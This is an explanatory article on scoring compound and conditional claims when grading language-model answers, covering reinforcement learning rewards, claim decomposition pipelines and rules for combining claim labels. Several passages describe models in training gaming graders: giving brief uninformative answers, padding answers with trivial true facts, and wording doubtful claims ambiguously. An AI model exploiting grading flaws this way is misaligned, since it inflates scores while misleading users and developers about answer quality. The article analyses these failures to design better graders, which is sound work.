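# Scoring compound and conditional claims when grading AI outputs

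## How AI answers are graded, and why partly true ones are hard to score

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. Its developers grade that text to measure how good the model is (evaluation) and to improve it (training). In both cases, a grader, which can be a person, an ordinary program or another language model, gives each answer a number. A grader whose scores train the model is a reward model, and a model that checks a claim or a whole answer against evidence is a verifier. One system often does both jobs.

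A multiple-choice answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Longer answers are harder to score because they usually mix correct and incorrect claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports that biographies written by the language model Qwen3-8B contained 30 claims on average, of which about 9 were correct. Forecasts can also be hard to score, since many predict an outcome only if something else happens first. The grader still has to give each answer a single number, and there are several defensible ways to do it.

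### From a grade to a training signal

Reinforcement learning uses grades to change the model. Developers give the model a prompt, and it generates several answers, which differ because chance plays a part in each. The grader scores the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats with many prompts.

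Group Relative Policy Optimization, a popular version of the method, compares each answer with the others in its group. It takes the answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is called the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

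Suppose the model samples four answers of four claims each, and they contain 3, 2, 2 and 1 true claims. A grader that scores each answer by its share of true claims gives 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. A grader that gives credit only for flawless answers gives four zeros, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that many developers work around this on problems with right-or-wrong rewards by keeping only those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

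A grader that gives credit for the share of claims that are true has a different problem. The algorithm applies an answer's advantage to every word in it, so the best of the four answers becomes more probable as a whole, including its false claim. Grading each claim separately does not prevent this if the grades are then combined into a single score. Training discourages the false claim only over many samples, as versions of the answer that include it score lower than versions that leave it out.

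Graders also make mistakes, and a model in training can come to exploit them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the reason why developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the drift. To compute it, take the answers that the trained model now gives and average the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), the ratio of the two models' probabilities for answer y to prompt x. The drift is zero if the two models behave identically. It grows quickly when the trained model favours answers that the starting model hardly ever gave. The developers choose β, the price of drift.

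This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. The ideal trained model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model produces a fully correct answer 20% of the time, and the grader gives 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else. With β = 2, the share of correct answers rises to about 29%, and with β = 0.5, to about 65%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Two answers with equal scores keep the same odds relative to each other as before training.

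The penalty matters in practice. Chen and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any answer in which a verifier found no contradiction with retrieved documents, and compared several penalty strengths. With β at 0.001, the model earned its reward by writing brief, uninformative answers, but at 0.003 the answers stayed informative. Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models now drop the penalty, partly because their rewards are harder to exploit. A model has much less room to exploit a check on a mathematics answer than a grade for partly true prose.

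### What an answer can contain

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "The Varnholt Bridge opened in 1931." (The bridge and all details about it are invented.) A conjunction, such as "The bridge opened in 1931 and Clara Voss designed it," joins claims with "and" and is true only if all of them are true. A disjunction, such as "Clara Voss or her brother designed the bridge," joins claims with "or" and is true if at least one of them is true. Both are compound claims, as is a statement with "because", which asserts two things and a link between them.

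A conditional claim has the form "if H, then E", as in "If the city council approves the repair budget this year, the bridge will reopen by the end of next year." H is the condition and E is the consequent. A hedged claim expresses doubt, in words or as a number, as in "The main span is probably 412 metres long." An abstention is an answer that does not make the claim, such as "I don't know how long the main span is."

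Models differ widely in how often they abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions, while o4-mini abstained on 1%.

Now take a user who asks about the bridge and its future, and receives this answer:

> The Varnholt Bridge is a suspension bridge. It opened in 1931. Clara Voss designed it. Its main span is 412 metres long. If the city council approves the repair budget this year, the bridge will reopen to traffic by the end of next year.

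| Label | Claim | Probability the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| A | It is a suspension bridge | 0.95 |
| B | It opened in 1931 | 0.9 |
| C | Clara Voss designed it | 0.7 |
| D | The main span is 412 metres long | 0.4 |
| H | The council approves the budget this year | 0.6 |
| E, if H | The bridge reopens by the end of next year | 0.8 |

These probabilities represent what the model "believes". The word is shorthand, but it has some basis. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, cites earlier findings that a model's internal activity and its replies to questions about its own certainty help predict whether it is right. None of the probabilities appear in the answer, so the user reads five unqualified sentences, and the one about the span sounds as sure as the one about the type of bridge.

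### The probability needed to grade it

The conditional probability P(E|H) is the probability of E in the cases where H is true, or P(H and E)/P(H). In the forecast, the probability that the bridge reopens on time if the council approves the budget is 0.8. The probability that both happen is lower, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, because the probability of approval is only 0.6. A grader that treats the forecast as a prediction that both events will happen is grading a much stronger claim than the model made.

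Rearranging the same formula gives the probability of any conjunction: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). If the truth of A doesn't affect the probability of B, the two are independent and P(B|A) equals P(B). If all four factual claims are independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.24. If they may be dependent, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. The upper limit is 0.4 because a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part.

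An expected score is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability. Training will tend to encourage the ways of answering that have higher expected scores. If a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, stating claim D has an expected score of 0.4, while leaving it out has an expected score of 0. Under this grading, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, with no credit for "I don't know".

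One proposal is to penalize errors. The instructions state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A claim with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point. Claim C is still worth stating because its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, but claim D now loses 0.2 points on average, so the model does better to abstain. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and claim B only breaks even.

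A training experiment is consistent with that calculation about incentives. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models with a separate reward for "I don't know" and varied its size. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

### The choices behind a single number

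Anyone grading the bridge answer has to decide whether to mark it as a whole or in parts, and that choice can change how two models compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives both counts in a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The error rate for o3 is nearly three times that of gpt-5-thinking when counted by claims and more than four times when counted by responses, even though the response count ignores minor errors.

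To grade an answer in parts, a grader must first split it into atomic claims, each of which can be treated as a single fact and checked alone. This takes more work than judging the whole answer at once. Chen and colleagues' verifier, which compared the whole response with the evidence in one pass, processed two to four times as many responses as a claim-by-claim method. But a single verdict on the whole answer doesn't show how much of it is wrong. Kalai and colleagues fit long answers into their theory by counting any response with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they concede that it would be natural to consider degrees of error.

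After marking each part, a grader needs a rule for combining the marks. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt with three requirements: the answer must have three bullet points, mention Paris, and not contain the word "travel". An answer that meets two of them earns 2/3 if the grader averages the marks and 0 if it multiplies them. For the four factual claims about the bridge, averaging gives an expected score of 0.74 and multiplying gives 0.24. Some rules also weight the parts. Lambert reproduces instructions for writing grading rubrics in which desirable features carry weights from 1 to 5 and common pitfalls carry −1 or −2.

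A grader cannot resolve some claims. Suppose a web search finds support for A and B, a page that contradicts D, and nothing about C, the claim about who designed the bridge. The answer scores 2 out of 4 if the grader counts C as wrong, 3 out of 4 if the grader counts it as right until refuted, and 2 out of 3 if the grader leaves it out. Reward models differ on this point. VeriScore, a widely used automatic measure, counts the claims that the evidence supports, so a claim the evidence doesn't address lowers the score as much as a false one. Chen and colleagues count only contradictions, so such a claim doesn't lower the score.

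The forecast can stay unresolved for other reasons. The council may not have voted yet, or it may have approved the budget with the deadline still a year away. Waiting will resolve both cases. But if the council rejects the budget, the condition has failed, and waiting will not show whether the bridge would have opened if the budget had been approved. A grader can call the claim void, meaning neither right nor wrong, but must still decide how a void claim affects the score.

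### When the model can change the answer

All of this treats the answer as fixed, which is reasonable for evaluation. If three of the four factual claims are true, a precision of 3/4 (the share of claims that the evidence supports) describes the answer fairly. In training, however, the model can change what it writes, so the scoring rule has to be judged by the changes it rewards.

The bridge answer has an expected precision score of 0.74. Deleting the claim about the span raises it to 0.85. Deleting everything except "It is a suspension bridge" raises it to 0.95, but doesn't help a user who wanted to know the length of the span. Adding four trivial statements that are each 99% certain to the original answer raises its score from 0.74 to 0.86, even though the dubious claim about the span is still there. These edits raise the score without improving the model's knowledge of bridges.

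Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) observed something close to the padding case in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with precision as the only reward. Averaged over six test sets, precision rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0. Yet when another language model compared the new answers with the original model's, it preferred the new ones only 43.5% of the time, which the researchers attributed to facts that were less relevant to the question. Lambert calls the general pattern over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it was supposed to track has begun to fall. In an early experiment by the same Meta-led team, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct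 facts about immigration law.

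## Splitting an answer into atomic claims

Most current systems use a language model to split the answer into atomic claims. The split affects the score by determining which claims the verifier checks and how many are in the denominator.

### From an answer to a list of labels

Suppose the answer about the Varnholt Bridge contains this sentence: "It opened in 1931, and Clara Voss, one of the finest engineers of her day, designed it." A typical pipeline processes it in five steps, though some systems merge or reorder them.

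1. Extract the claims: "It opened in 1931", "Clara Voss designed it" and "Clara Voss was one of the finest engineers of her day".
2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. "It opened in 1931" becomes "The Varnholt Bridge opened in 1931".
3. Drop what nobody can check, here the opinion about Voss.
4. Retrieve evidence for each remaining claim from the web or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.
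5. Label each claim by comparing it with the passages found.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina et al., 2026) describes the same process as three functions. A decomposer splits a sentence into claims c₁ to cₙ, and a retriever returns a set of passages Eᵢ for each claim cᵢ. A verifier then takes cᵢ and Eᵢ and outputs a label yᵢ, either "supported" or "not supported".

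Most sentences in long answers state facts. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, had people split 500 Chinese answers by hand. Of 2,907 sentences, 2,484 stated facts, 258 gave opinions and 64 gave instructions. The factual sentences contained 4,956 atomic claims, or about two per factual sentence and ten per answer.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) traces how the three automatic measures that set the pattern for this work each responded to the one before. FActScore (2023) split text into atomic facts, each with a single piece of information, but its extraction method suited only biographies. SAFE (2024) extended the idea to other subjects and added two steps, one to rewrite vague references and another to discard claims irrelevant to the question. According to the VeriScore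 paper (2024), SAFE's relevance check also discarded many checkable claims. VeriScore removes the check and extracts only verifiable claims. It reads the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step.

Later methods focus on the quality of the split. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, a method built at Microsoft Research that adds a stage to check for ambiguity. "They will update the policy next year" is ambiguous unless the context shows who "they" are, which policy it is and which year. If readers would probably agree on one meaning, Claimify rewrites the sentence to state it. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear and checkable. It dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the language model it used.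 Dropping ambiguous sentences is a sensible precaution for a fact-checker but risky for a reward model, because a model in training could keep a doubtful claim from being counted by wording it ambiguously.

Magomere and colleagues instead trained the decomposer itself. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a much larger one on about 13,700 sentences, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that gave equal weight to correct formatting, leading the verifier to the right verdict, and passing a quality checklist. Over six test settings, the trained decomposer reached 71.75% on macro-F1, a score that balances errors on supported and unsupported text. The same model without this training reached 69.76% using VeriScore's instructions, so the gain was small for a fair amount of training.

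### What makes a split a good one

Metropolitansky and Larson judge a split by three criteria. The first is entailment, which means that if the source text is true, every extracted claim must also be true. A claim that fails this test can let a false answer pass verification. In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) describes a false statement about Lanny Flaherty that a decomposer could turn into the true statement that he was born on December 18, 1949. The verifier would then approve a claim that the answer never made.

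Coverage means that the claims capture all the checkable information and leave out the rest. For example, one method might split "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" into "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes". Another might extract the two numbers. Both methods identify the sentence as containing facts, but the first keeps an opinion and loses both numbers.

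The remaining criterion, decontextualization, requires a claim to stand alone without changing its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson found people's judgements of this too subjective, so they compare verdicts instead. They write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, retrieve evidence for both versions and check whether the verdicts differ. Missing context is a problem mainly when it changes the verdict. In their example, John Smith, a guest on a podcast episode about electric vehicles, supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is clear on its own, but a search could turn up his opposition to regulation in health care, and the verifier would then mark the claim false. By contrast, "The court helped secure Bush's presidency", from a sentence about the Florida recount, needs no added context by this standard, even though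 it doesn't name the court.

Huang adds a measure of repetition, which matters if an answer's score depends on the number of supported claims. Huang groups overlapping claims into clusters and computes −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of claims in cluster C. The result is log 4, or about 1.39, for four distinct claims. It is 0 for four paraphrases of one claim, and also 0 if the decomposer returns the original text unsplit.

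### How small is an atom?

None of these criteria determines how far to split. Following Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, Zhang and colleagues define an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact about a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. In practice, it is hard to tell when a fact is indivisible. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" plainly contains two claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". They leave atomicity out of their criteria for that reason, and because earlier studies found that finer splits do not consistently improve fact-checking.

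How a grader splits a claim changes the score. Suppose an answer says that a bridge's main span is 412 metres long, but the real figure is 380. Graded as one claim, the statement earns 0 out of 1. If the grader splits it into "The bridge has a main span", "The main span is longer than 300 metres" and "The main span is 412 metres long", it earns 2 out of 3, even though the user has received the same wrong number.

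Existing methods split answers into very different numbers of claims. In the comparison by Magomere and colleagues, FActScore's instructions produced 22.92 claims per input on average, their own decomposer produced 8.14, and DyDecomp, which learns when to split, produced 1.66. If one claim is false, precision is about 96% with 23 claims and 50% with two. Magomere and colleagues therefore define the right claim size as the one the verifier handles best. This is practical, but it means that a precision score can't be interpreted without knowing which decomposer and verifier produced it.

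Event semantics, an approach from linguistics, offers a more principled way to find atoms. It represents "The juggler performs at a party" as a list of conditions: there is a juggler, there is a performance, the juggler is the one performing, there is a party, and the performance is at the party. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) treats each condition as an atom. The approach still produces some nonsense, such as the atom "The thing being swept is up," which the paper's model extracted from a sentence about a man who "sweeps up" where a can spilled.

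The researchers also tested whether judging the atoms gives more accurate verdicts than judging the whole sentence. Six language models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The models were right 82% to 90% of the time when they judged the whole sentence. When the researchers derived the verdict from the models' own labels for the atoms, accuracy fell for all six, by 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points.

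### Sentences that do not come apart

Listing atomic claims amounts to asserting that each one is true. This works for a sentence built with "and", but many other sentences lose or change their meaning when split, as these examples show.

| Sentence | Claims from a plain split | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed because its cables had corroded. | The bridge closed. Its cables had corroded. | Nobody checks the cause. |
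| Only the Varnholt Bridge charges a toll. | The Varnholt Bridge charges a toll. | Nobody checks the other bridges. |
| The bridge has never carried trains and trams at the same time. | It has never carried trains. It has never carried trams. | The parts deny more than the sentence does. |
| A guidebook says the span is 412 metres long. | The span is 412 metres long. | The guidebook's claim becomes the answer's own. |
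| Clara Voss or her brother designed the bridge. | Clara Voss designed it. Her brother designed it. | A true sentence gets a false part. |
| If the council approves the budget, the bridge will reopen. | The council approves the budget. The bridge will reopen. | The sentence asserts neither part. |

Splitting a sentence that contains "because" or "only" makes the grader too lenient, since the parts leave out some of the sentence's meaning. A model could invent a cause for every event it mentions and lose no marks, as long as the events were real. Splitting a sentence that contains a negation, "or" or "if" makes the grader too harsh, because the parts include claims the model didn't make. Splitting an attributed claim can cause either error. The grader deducts a mark for a correct report of the guidebook's mistake, and awards one for an invented quotation if the number in it is right.

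Some current systems drop the causal link by design. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) instruct their decomposer to split "A because B" into A and B. In their example, "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" becomes "The database crashed at 09:18 UTC" and "The website went offline". Each part is a single statement and no name, date or number has disappeared, so the split scores perfectly on two of their measures. But both parts could be true even if a power cut, rather than the crash, took the website down. The omission matters for their data, since 72% of the sentences in one of their test sets contained "because". Tran, Mai and Le handle attribution more carefully, telling the decomposer to keep reporting verbs and never to turn a reported intention into an event.

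Splitting can also expose an error that a single verdict hides. Tran and colleagues show this with two claims from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims for fact-checking. Both say that in nerve cells grown from stem cells, expression of APOE4, a variant of a human gene, increases the production of the protein amyloid beta and the phosphorylation (chemical modification) of the protein tau. One adds that this *delays* the degeneration of a type of neuron, and the other that it *causes* the degeneration. Tran and colleagues list the first claim as true and the second as false.

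Their verifier, reading each claim whole, labelled both as supported. Splitting each claim into three parts gave these verdicts:

| Part | "Delaying" version | "Causing" version |
|---|---|---|
| APOE4 expression increases amyloid beta production | Supported | Supported |
| APOE4 expression increases tau phosphorylation | Supported | Supported |
| APOE4 expression delays / causes the degeneration | Supported | Refuted |

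In the "causing" version, evidence for the first two parts no longer hides the problem with the third. The true and false labels may be swapped, since APOE4 is a well-known genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease and one would expect it to harm neurons. If so, the verifier's verdicts on the last part were wrong too, but the example still shows that changing one verb can make one of three parts false.

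The split also omits that the finding concerns cells grown from stem cells, and its third part attributes the effect on the neurons directly to APOE4, while the original attributes it to the increases in the two proteins. The verdict on the whole claim also depends on how the system combines the labels for the parts. Tran and colleagues describe a majority vote in one place, but elsewhere they say that one refuted part refutes the whole claim. Under a majority vote, the "causing" version would still count as supported, by two to one.

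On SciFact as a whole, splitting raised their verifier's accuracy from 54% to 80%. The gain is large partly because the starting accuracy was low. By their count, 124 of the 188 claims were false, so a verifier that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66%. On FEVER, a collection of mostly simple claims, splitting changed accuracy by only 0.2 points.

### Splitting "if H, then E"

A conditional claim fails the entailment test as soon as a decomposer splits it into H and E. The forecast about the bridge can be right without the council ever approving the budget, and it doesn't say that the bridge will reopen. A grader that checks the two parts separately would give these marks:

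| Council approves (H) | Bridge reopens on time (E) | Marks for the two parts | What happened to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 of 2 | It came true |
| Yes | No | 1 of 2 | It failed |
| No | Yes | 1 of 2 | Its condition failed |
| No | No | 0 of 2 | Its condition failed |

The forecast earns half marks for the only outcome that proves it wrong. It earns nothing if the council rejects the budget and the bridge stays shut, even though someone making this forecast might expect exactly that.

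The split also distorts the incentive to make conditional forecasts. The model in the running example gives the budget a 60% chance of passing, and the bridge an 80% chance of reopening on time if it does. If the bridge cannot reopen without the money, the two parts, that the budget passes and that the bridge reopens on time, have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.48. The expected share of true parts is therefore 0.54, even though the model is 80% sure of its conditional claim. Choosing a condition that is nearly certain to hold would raise the score without making the forecast more useful. This conclusion comes from the arithmetic of the scoring rule, not from a training experiment.

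### Keeping the links between the parts

One remedy is to record how the parts relate before separating them. Magomere and colleagues built a decomposer that has to identify relationships such as cause, attribution, time order and negation, and then write claims that preserve them. For the corroded cables, it could keep "Corrosion of the cables caused the bridge to close" as a separate claim. The output is still a flat list, so this works only when a single claim can state the whole relationship, and statements joined by "or" or "if" have to stay whole.

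*TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) keeps the logical structure of a compound claim by having a decomposer return both the atomic claims and a formula that connects them. Four verifiers with different instructions, one of them told to be sceptical of causal claims, vote on each atomic claim, and the system evaluates the formula. "A and B" requires both parts to be true, "A or B" requires at least one, and "not A" reverses the verdict on A. If the evidence does not settle a part, the system marks it as unknown, and the formula determines whether the whole is unknown too. For example, if A is true, "A or B" is true even if B is unknown. If the system cannot parse the formula, it falls back on a majority vote.

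The formula fixes the treatment of "or" and negation. Gaddam and colleagues replace "if A then B" with "(not A) or B", so every forecast whose condition fails counts as true. Under that reading, the bridge forecast has a probability of 0.4 + 0.48 = 0.88, higher than the 0.8 the model gave it. People have long disputed whether "if" means this.

Their experiment provides little evidence about whether the logic helps, because the formulas had few definite verdicts on the parts to combine. On short political statements from a collection called LIAR, the system answered "uncertain" about 82% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler version without the formulas. Its accuracy was 49.5% when "uncertain" was counted as false and 52% when it was counted as true. BERT, a much older type of language model that the researchers trained on the same collection, reached 65.2%. Gaddam and colleagues attribute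 the poor results mostly to the retrieval step, which searched a limited set of documents.

Another approach splits a claim to find evidence, then checks that evidence against the full claim. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) divided claims by who, what, when, where, why and how, and asked a model to find evidence for each. On FEVER, this cut the accuracy of Gemma2-9B, a small open model, from 88.7% to 61.1%. They then had the model compare the evidence with the full claim and revise its verdict, which raised accuracy to 78.7%. They tested three models on four datasets, and splitting reduced accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations. The second check recovered about 53% of the loss.

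The check against the full claim can still miss cases where separate sources support the parts of a claim but not the whole. For the claim "Clara Voss designed the suspension bridge that opened in Varnholt in 1931", one page might show that Voss designed a suspension bridge, and another that the Varnholt Bridge opened in 1931, but the first page may be about a bridge in a different town. Dey and Collomosse call this patchwork aggregation and add a final step to catch it. The step scores each three-sentence stretch of the evidence against the full claim and can overturn a "supported" verdict when no stretch strongly supports the whole claim. This raised accuracy in nine of the twelve combinations compared with the second check alone. Their results and those of Srikanth and Rudinger suggest that a grader should keep a verdict on the whole claim alongside the verdicts on its parts.

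### Miller's objection to counting

Even a perfect split of a sentence built only with "and" has a problem, which philosophers of science found in the 1970s. They wanted to say how one false theory could be closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) begins from the same intuition, that some falsehoods do better than others at getting at the truth. Counting the true parts is an obvious way to measure this. The Tichý–Oddie measure, as set out in *Engineering Semantic Communication* (2022), does so in a general form:

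truthlikeness = 1 − average of (number of atoms that differ from the truth / total number of atoms)

where the average runs over all the possible situations in which the statement would be true. A statement that describes one situation completely simply gets its share of correct atoms. A statement that is true in every situation, and so conveys nothing, gets 1/2.

David Miller objected in 1974 that the count of correct parts depends on the vocabulary used to state them. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster says "not hot, but rainy and windy" and gets two of three parts right. Another says "not hot, not rainy, not windy" and gets none right, so the first seems closer to the truth.

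The same weather can be described with different basic terms. Keeping "hot", we can call weather "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first forecaster predicted rain and wind without heat, so that forecast is neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan. The second predicted no heat, rain or wind, so that forecast is both Minnesotan and Arizonan.

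| Forecast | Score with "hot", "rainy", "windy" | Score with "hot", "Minnesotan", "Arizonan" |
|---|---|---|
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The ranking has reversed, although neither forecaster has changed their forecast. Logic alone cannot justify dismissing the new words as artificial, because someone who grew up with Miller's terms could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and would find our word artificial.

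The same reversal can happen with ordinary words. Suppose a bridge opened in 1931 and closed in 1961, after 30 years of service. Answer X gives the years as 1932 and 1962, and answer Y gives them as 1932 and 1961. If the decomposer extracts the opening and closing years, X gets 0 of 2 and Y gets 1 of 2. If it extracts the opening year and the length of service, X gets 1 of 2, because its dates imply 30 years, and Y gets 0 of 2, because its dates imply 29. Both lists are complete and follow from the answers.

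Peter Urbach accepted the argument and concluded that closeness to the truth is not objective. Realists about properties answer that some terms describe real features of the world and others are constructed from them, so we should count heat and rain but not "Minnesotan". This answer works better for Miller's example than for the bridge, whose closing year and length of service are equally real. Another reply is that the argument proves too much, because similar redefinitions would also upset ordinary judgements about which of two numerical predictions is more accurate, and few people want to give those up. A further proposal is to count known sentences instead of true ones, because under certain assumptions the number of known sentences stays the same in translation.

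The most useful reply for grading ties the vocabulary to someone's interests. A user who asks how long the bridge was in service has already chosen the terms, and X is the better answer in those terms. A grader can follow this by using the question to fix the list of points to check before reading any answers. The pipelines described here take the points from each answer, so they can score two answers to the same question in different vocabularies.

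### How far the labels can be trusted

Amatya and colleagues tested how stable these measurements are while comparing five ways of training models to be more factual. They scored the models' long answers with VeriScore, and when they ran it twice on the same answers, the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Some differences will be harmless changes of wording, but others change the number of claims and therefore the score.

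Changing the evidence had a larger effect. The researchers used the same verifier to check claims in biographies first against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote long answers. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 35% to 14%. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported, while nearly everything Wikipedia supported also had support on the web. This suggests that the drop came more from gaps in the articles than from errors that the web search had missed. The ranking also changed, with two of the five trained models moving from slightly below the untrained one to slightly above it.

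The pipeline counted some claims that it should have excluded. It extracted bare song titles from a singer's biography and labelled them as supported. It also counted "Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader" twice, in versions that differed only by a grammatical error. Removing claims that were irrelevant to the question lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied questions. Precision also depends on how answers with no extracted claims are scored. One model often wrote so little that the pipeline found no claims, and VeriScore gave those answers a precision of zero. Excluding those answers raised the model's average precision on the varied questions from 10% to 78%.

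To see how often the labels were right, two of the researchers independently checked 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all. They agreed on whether the web evidence supported a claim 78% of the time, and VeriScore matched them on 84% of the claims they agreed on. The claims they disagreed on, which the 84% leaves out, are presumably harder.

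VeriScore's errors were mostly rejections of claims that had support. Among the claims on which the two people agreed, it was correct on 97% of those it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. As a rough illustration, suppose an answer has 20 claims and VeriScore accepts 10. At those rates, about 9.7 of the accepted claims and 3.5 of the rejected ones have support, so the real share is 66%, while the reported precision is 50%. An evaluator comparing models could allow for a consistent underestimate. In training, though, each wrongly rejected claim lowers the reward for an answer that was right.

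## Combining the marks for the parts

Once each claim has a label, the grader can use any of five simple rules to turn the labels into one score. In the table, S is the number of claims that the evidence supports and T is the total number of claims.

| Rule | Score | Score if 3 of 4 claims have support |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | S/T | 0.75 |
| Smoothed precision | S/(T + 1) | 0.6 |
| F1 at a target of K claims | 2PR/(P + R), where P = S/T and R is the smaller of S/K and 1 | 0.75 if K = 4, 0.43 if K = 10 |
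| Penalized sum | S − c(T − S) | 2 if c = 1, 0 if c = 3 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if the grader finds no claim wrong, otherwise 0 | 0 |

The Meta-led team of Chen and colleagues introduced smoothed precision, which adds 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of wanted facts that the answer includes. Nobody can list every fact that a long answer might include, so this version of F1 sets a target number K, and an answer with K supported claims has full recall.

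### When one more claim raises the score

The simplest change a model in training can make to an answer is to add a claim that is true with probability p. Suppose for now that the verifier makes no mistakes, so p is also the probability that the claim earns credit.

Under precision, let m be the average probability of the T claims already in the answer. Adding a claim with probability p changes the expected score from m to (Tm + p)/(T + 1). The difference is (p − m)/(T + 1), so the addition raises the expected score exactly when p is greater than m. For example, adding a claim with a 90% chance of being true lowers the expected score if the other claims average 95%, while adding one with a 40% chance raises it if the others average 30%.

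Smoothed precision is the precision of the same answer with one false claim added. A new claim raises the expected score when p is greater than the current expected score. This threshold is always lower than m, by a lot for short answers and by a little for long ones. If an answer has ten claims at 95% each, the threshold is 9.5/11, or about 0.86, so adding a claim at 90% raises the expected score. With 50 such claims, the threshold is about 0.93, so adding the same claim lowers the expected score.

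Under the penalized sum, a claim with probability p of being correct adds p − c(1 − p) to the expected score, where c is the penalty for a wrong claim. Including the claim raises the expected score when p is greater than c/(1 + c), whatever else the answer contains. This threshold is 0.5 at c = 1 and 0.75 at c = 3. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers, which sets the threshold at t.

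Under the all-or-nothing rule, adding a claim multiplies the expected score by the probability that the new claim is true given that all the others are. If the claims are independent, this is just the new claim's own probability of being true, p. A probability can't be more than 1, so adding a claim never raises the expected score. The expected score stays the same if the other claims already imply the new one, as when "It opened in the 1930s" follows "It opened in 1931".

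F1 is more complicated because the threshold changes when the answer reaches the target of K supported claims. While S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). If the answer has fewer than K claims, adding one raises the expected score when p is greater than half the current expected score. That threshold is always below 0.5, so any claim that is more likely true than false is worth adding, and so are many that are probably false. Once the answer has K supported claims, recall is full and the formula becomes 2S/(T + S). Further claims can then raise the score only by raising precision, so the threshold jumps to slightly more than the current precision. For an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20, it is about 0.76. If the answer has no errors, adding claims can't raise its score.

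These are the expected scores for the Varnholt Bridge answer as the model adds its four factual claims, from most to least certain. The claims have probabilities of 0.95 (type of bridge), 0.9 (opening year), 0.7 (designer) and 0.4 (span length).

| Claims stated | Precision | Smoothed precision | F1, K = 4 | Sum, c = 1 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
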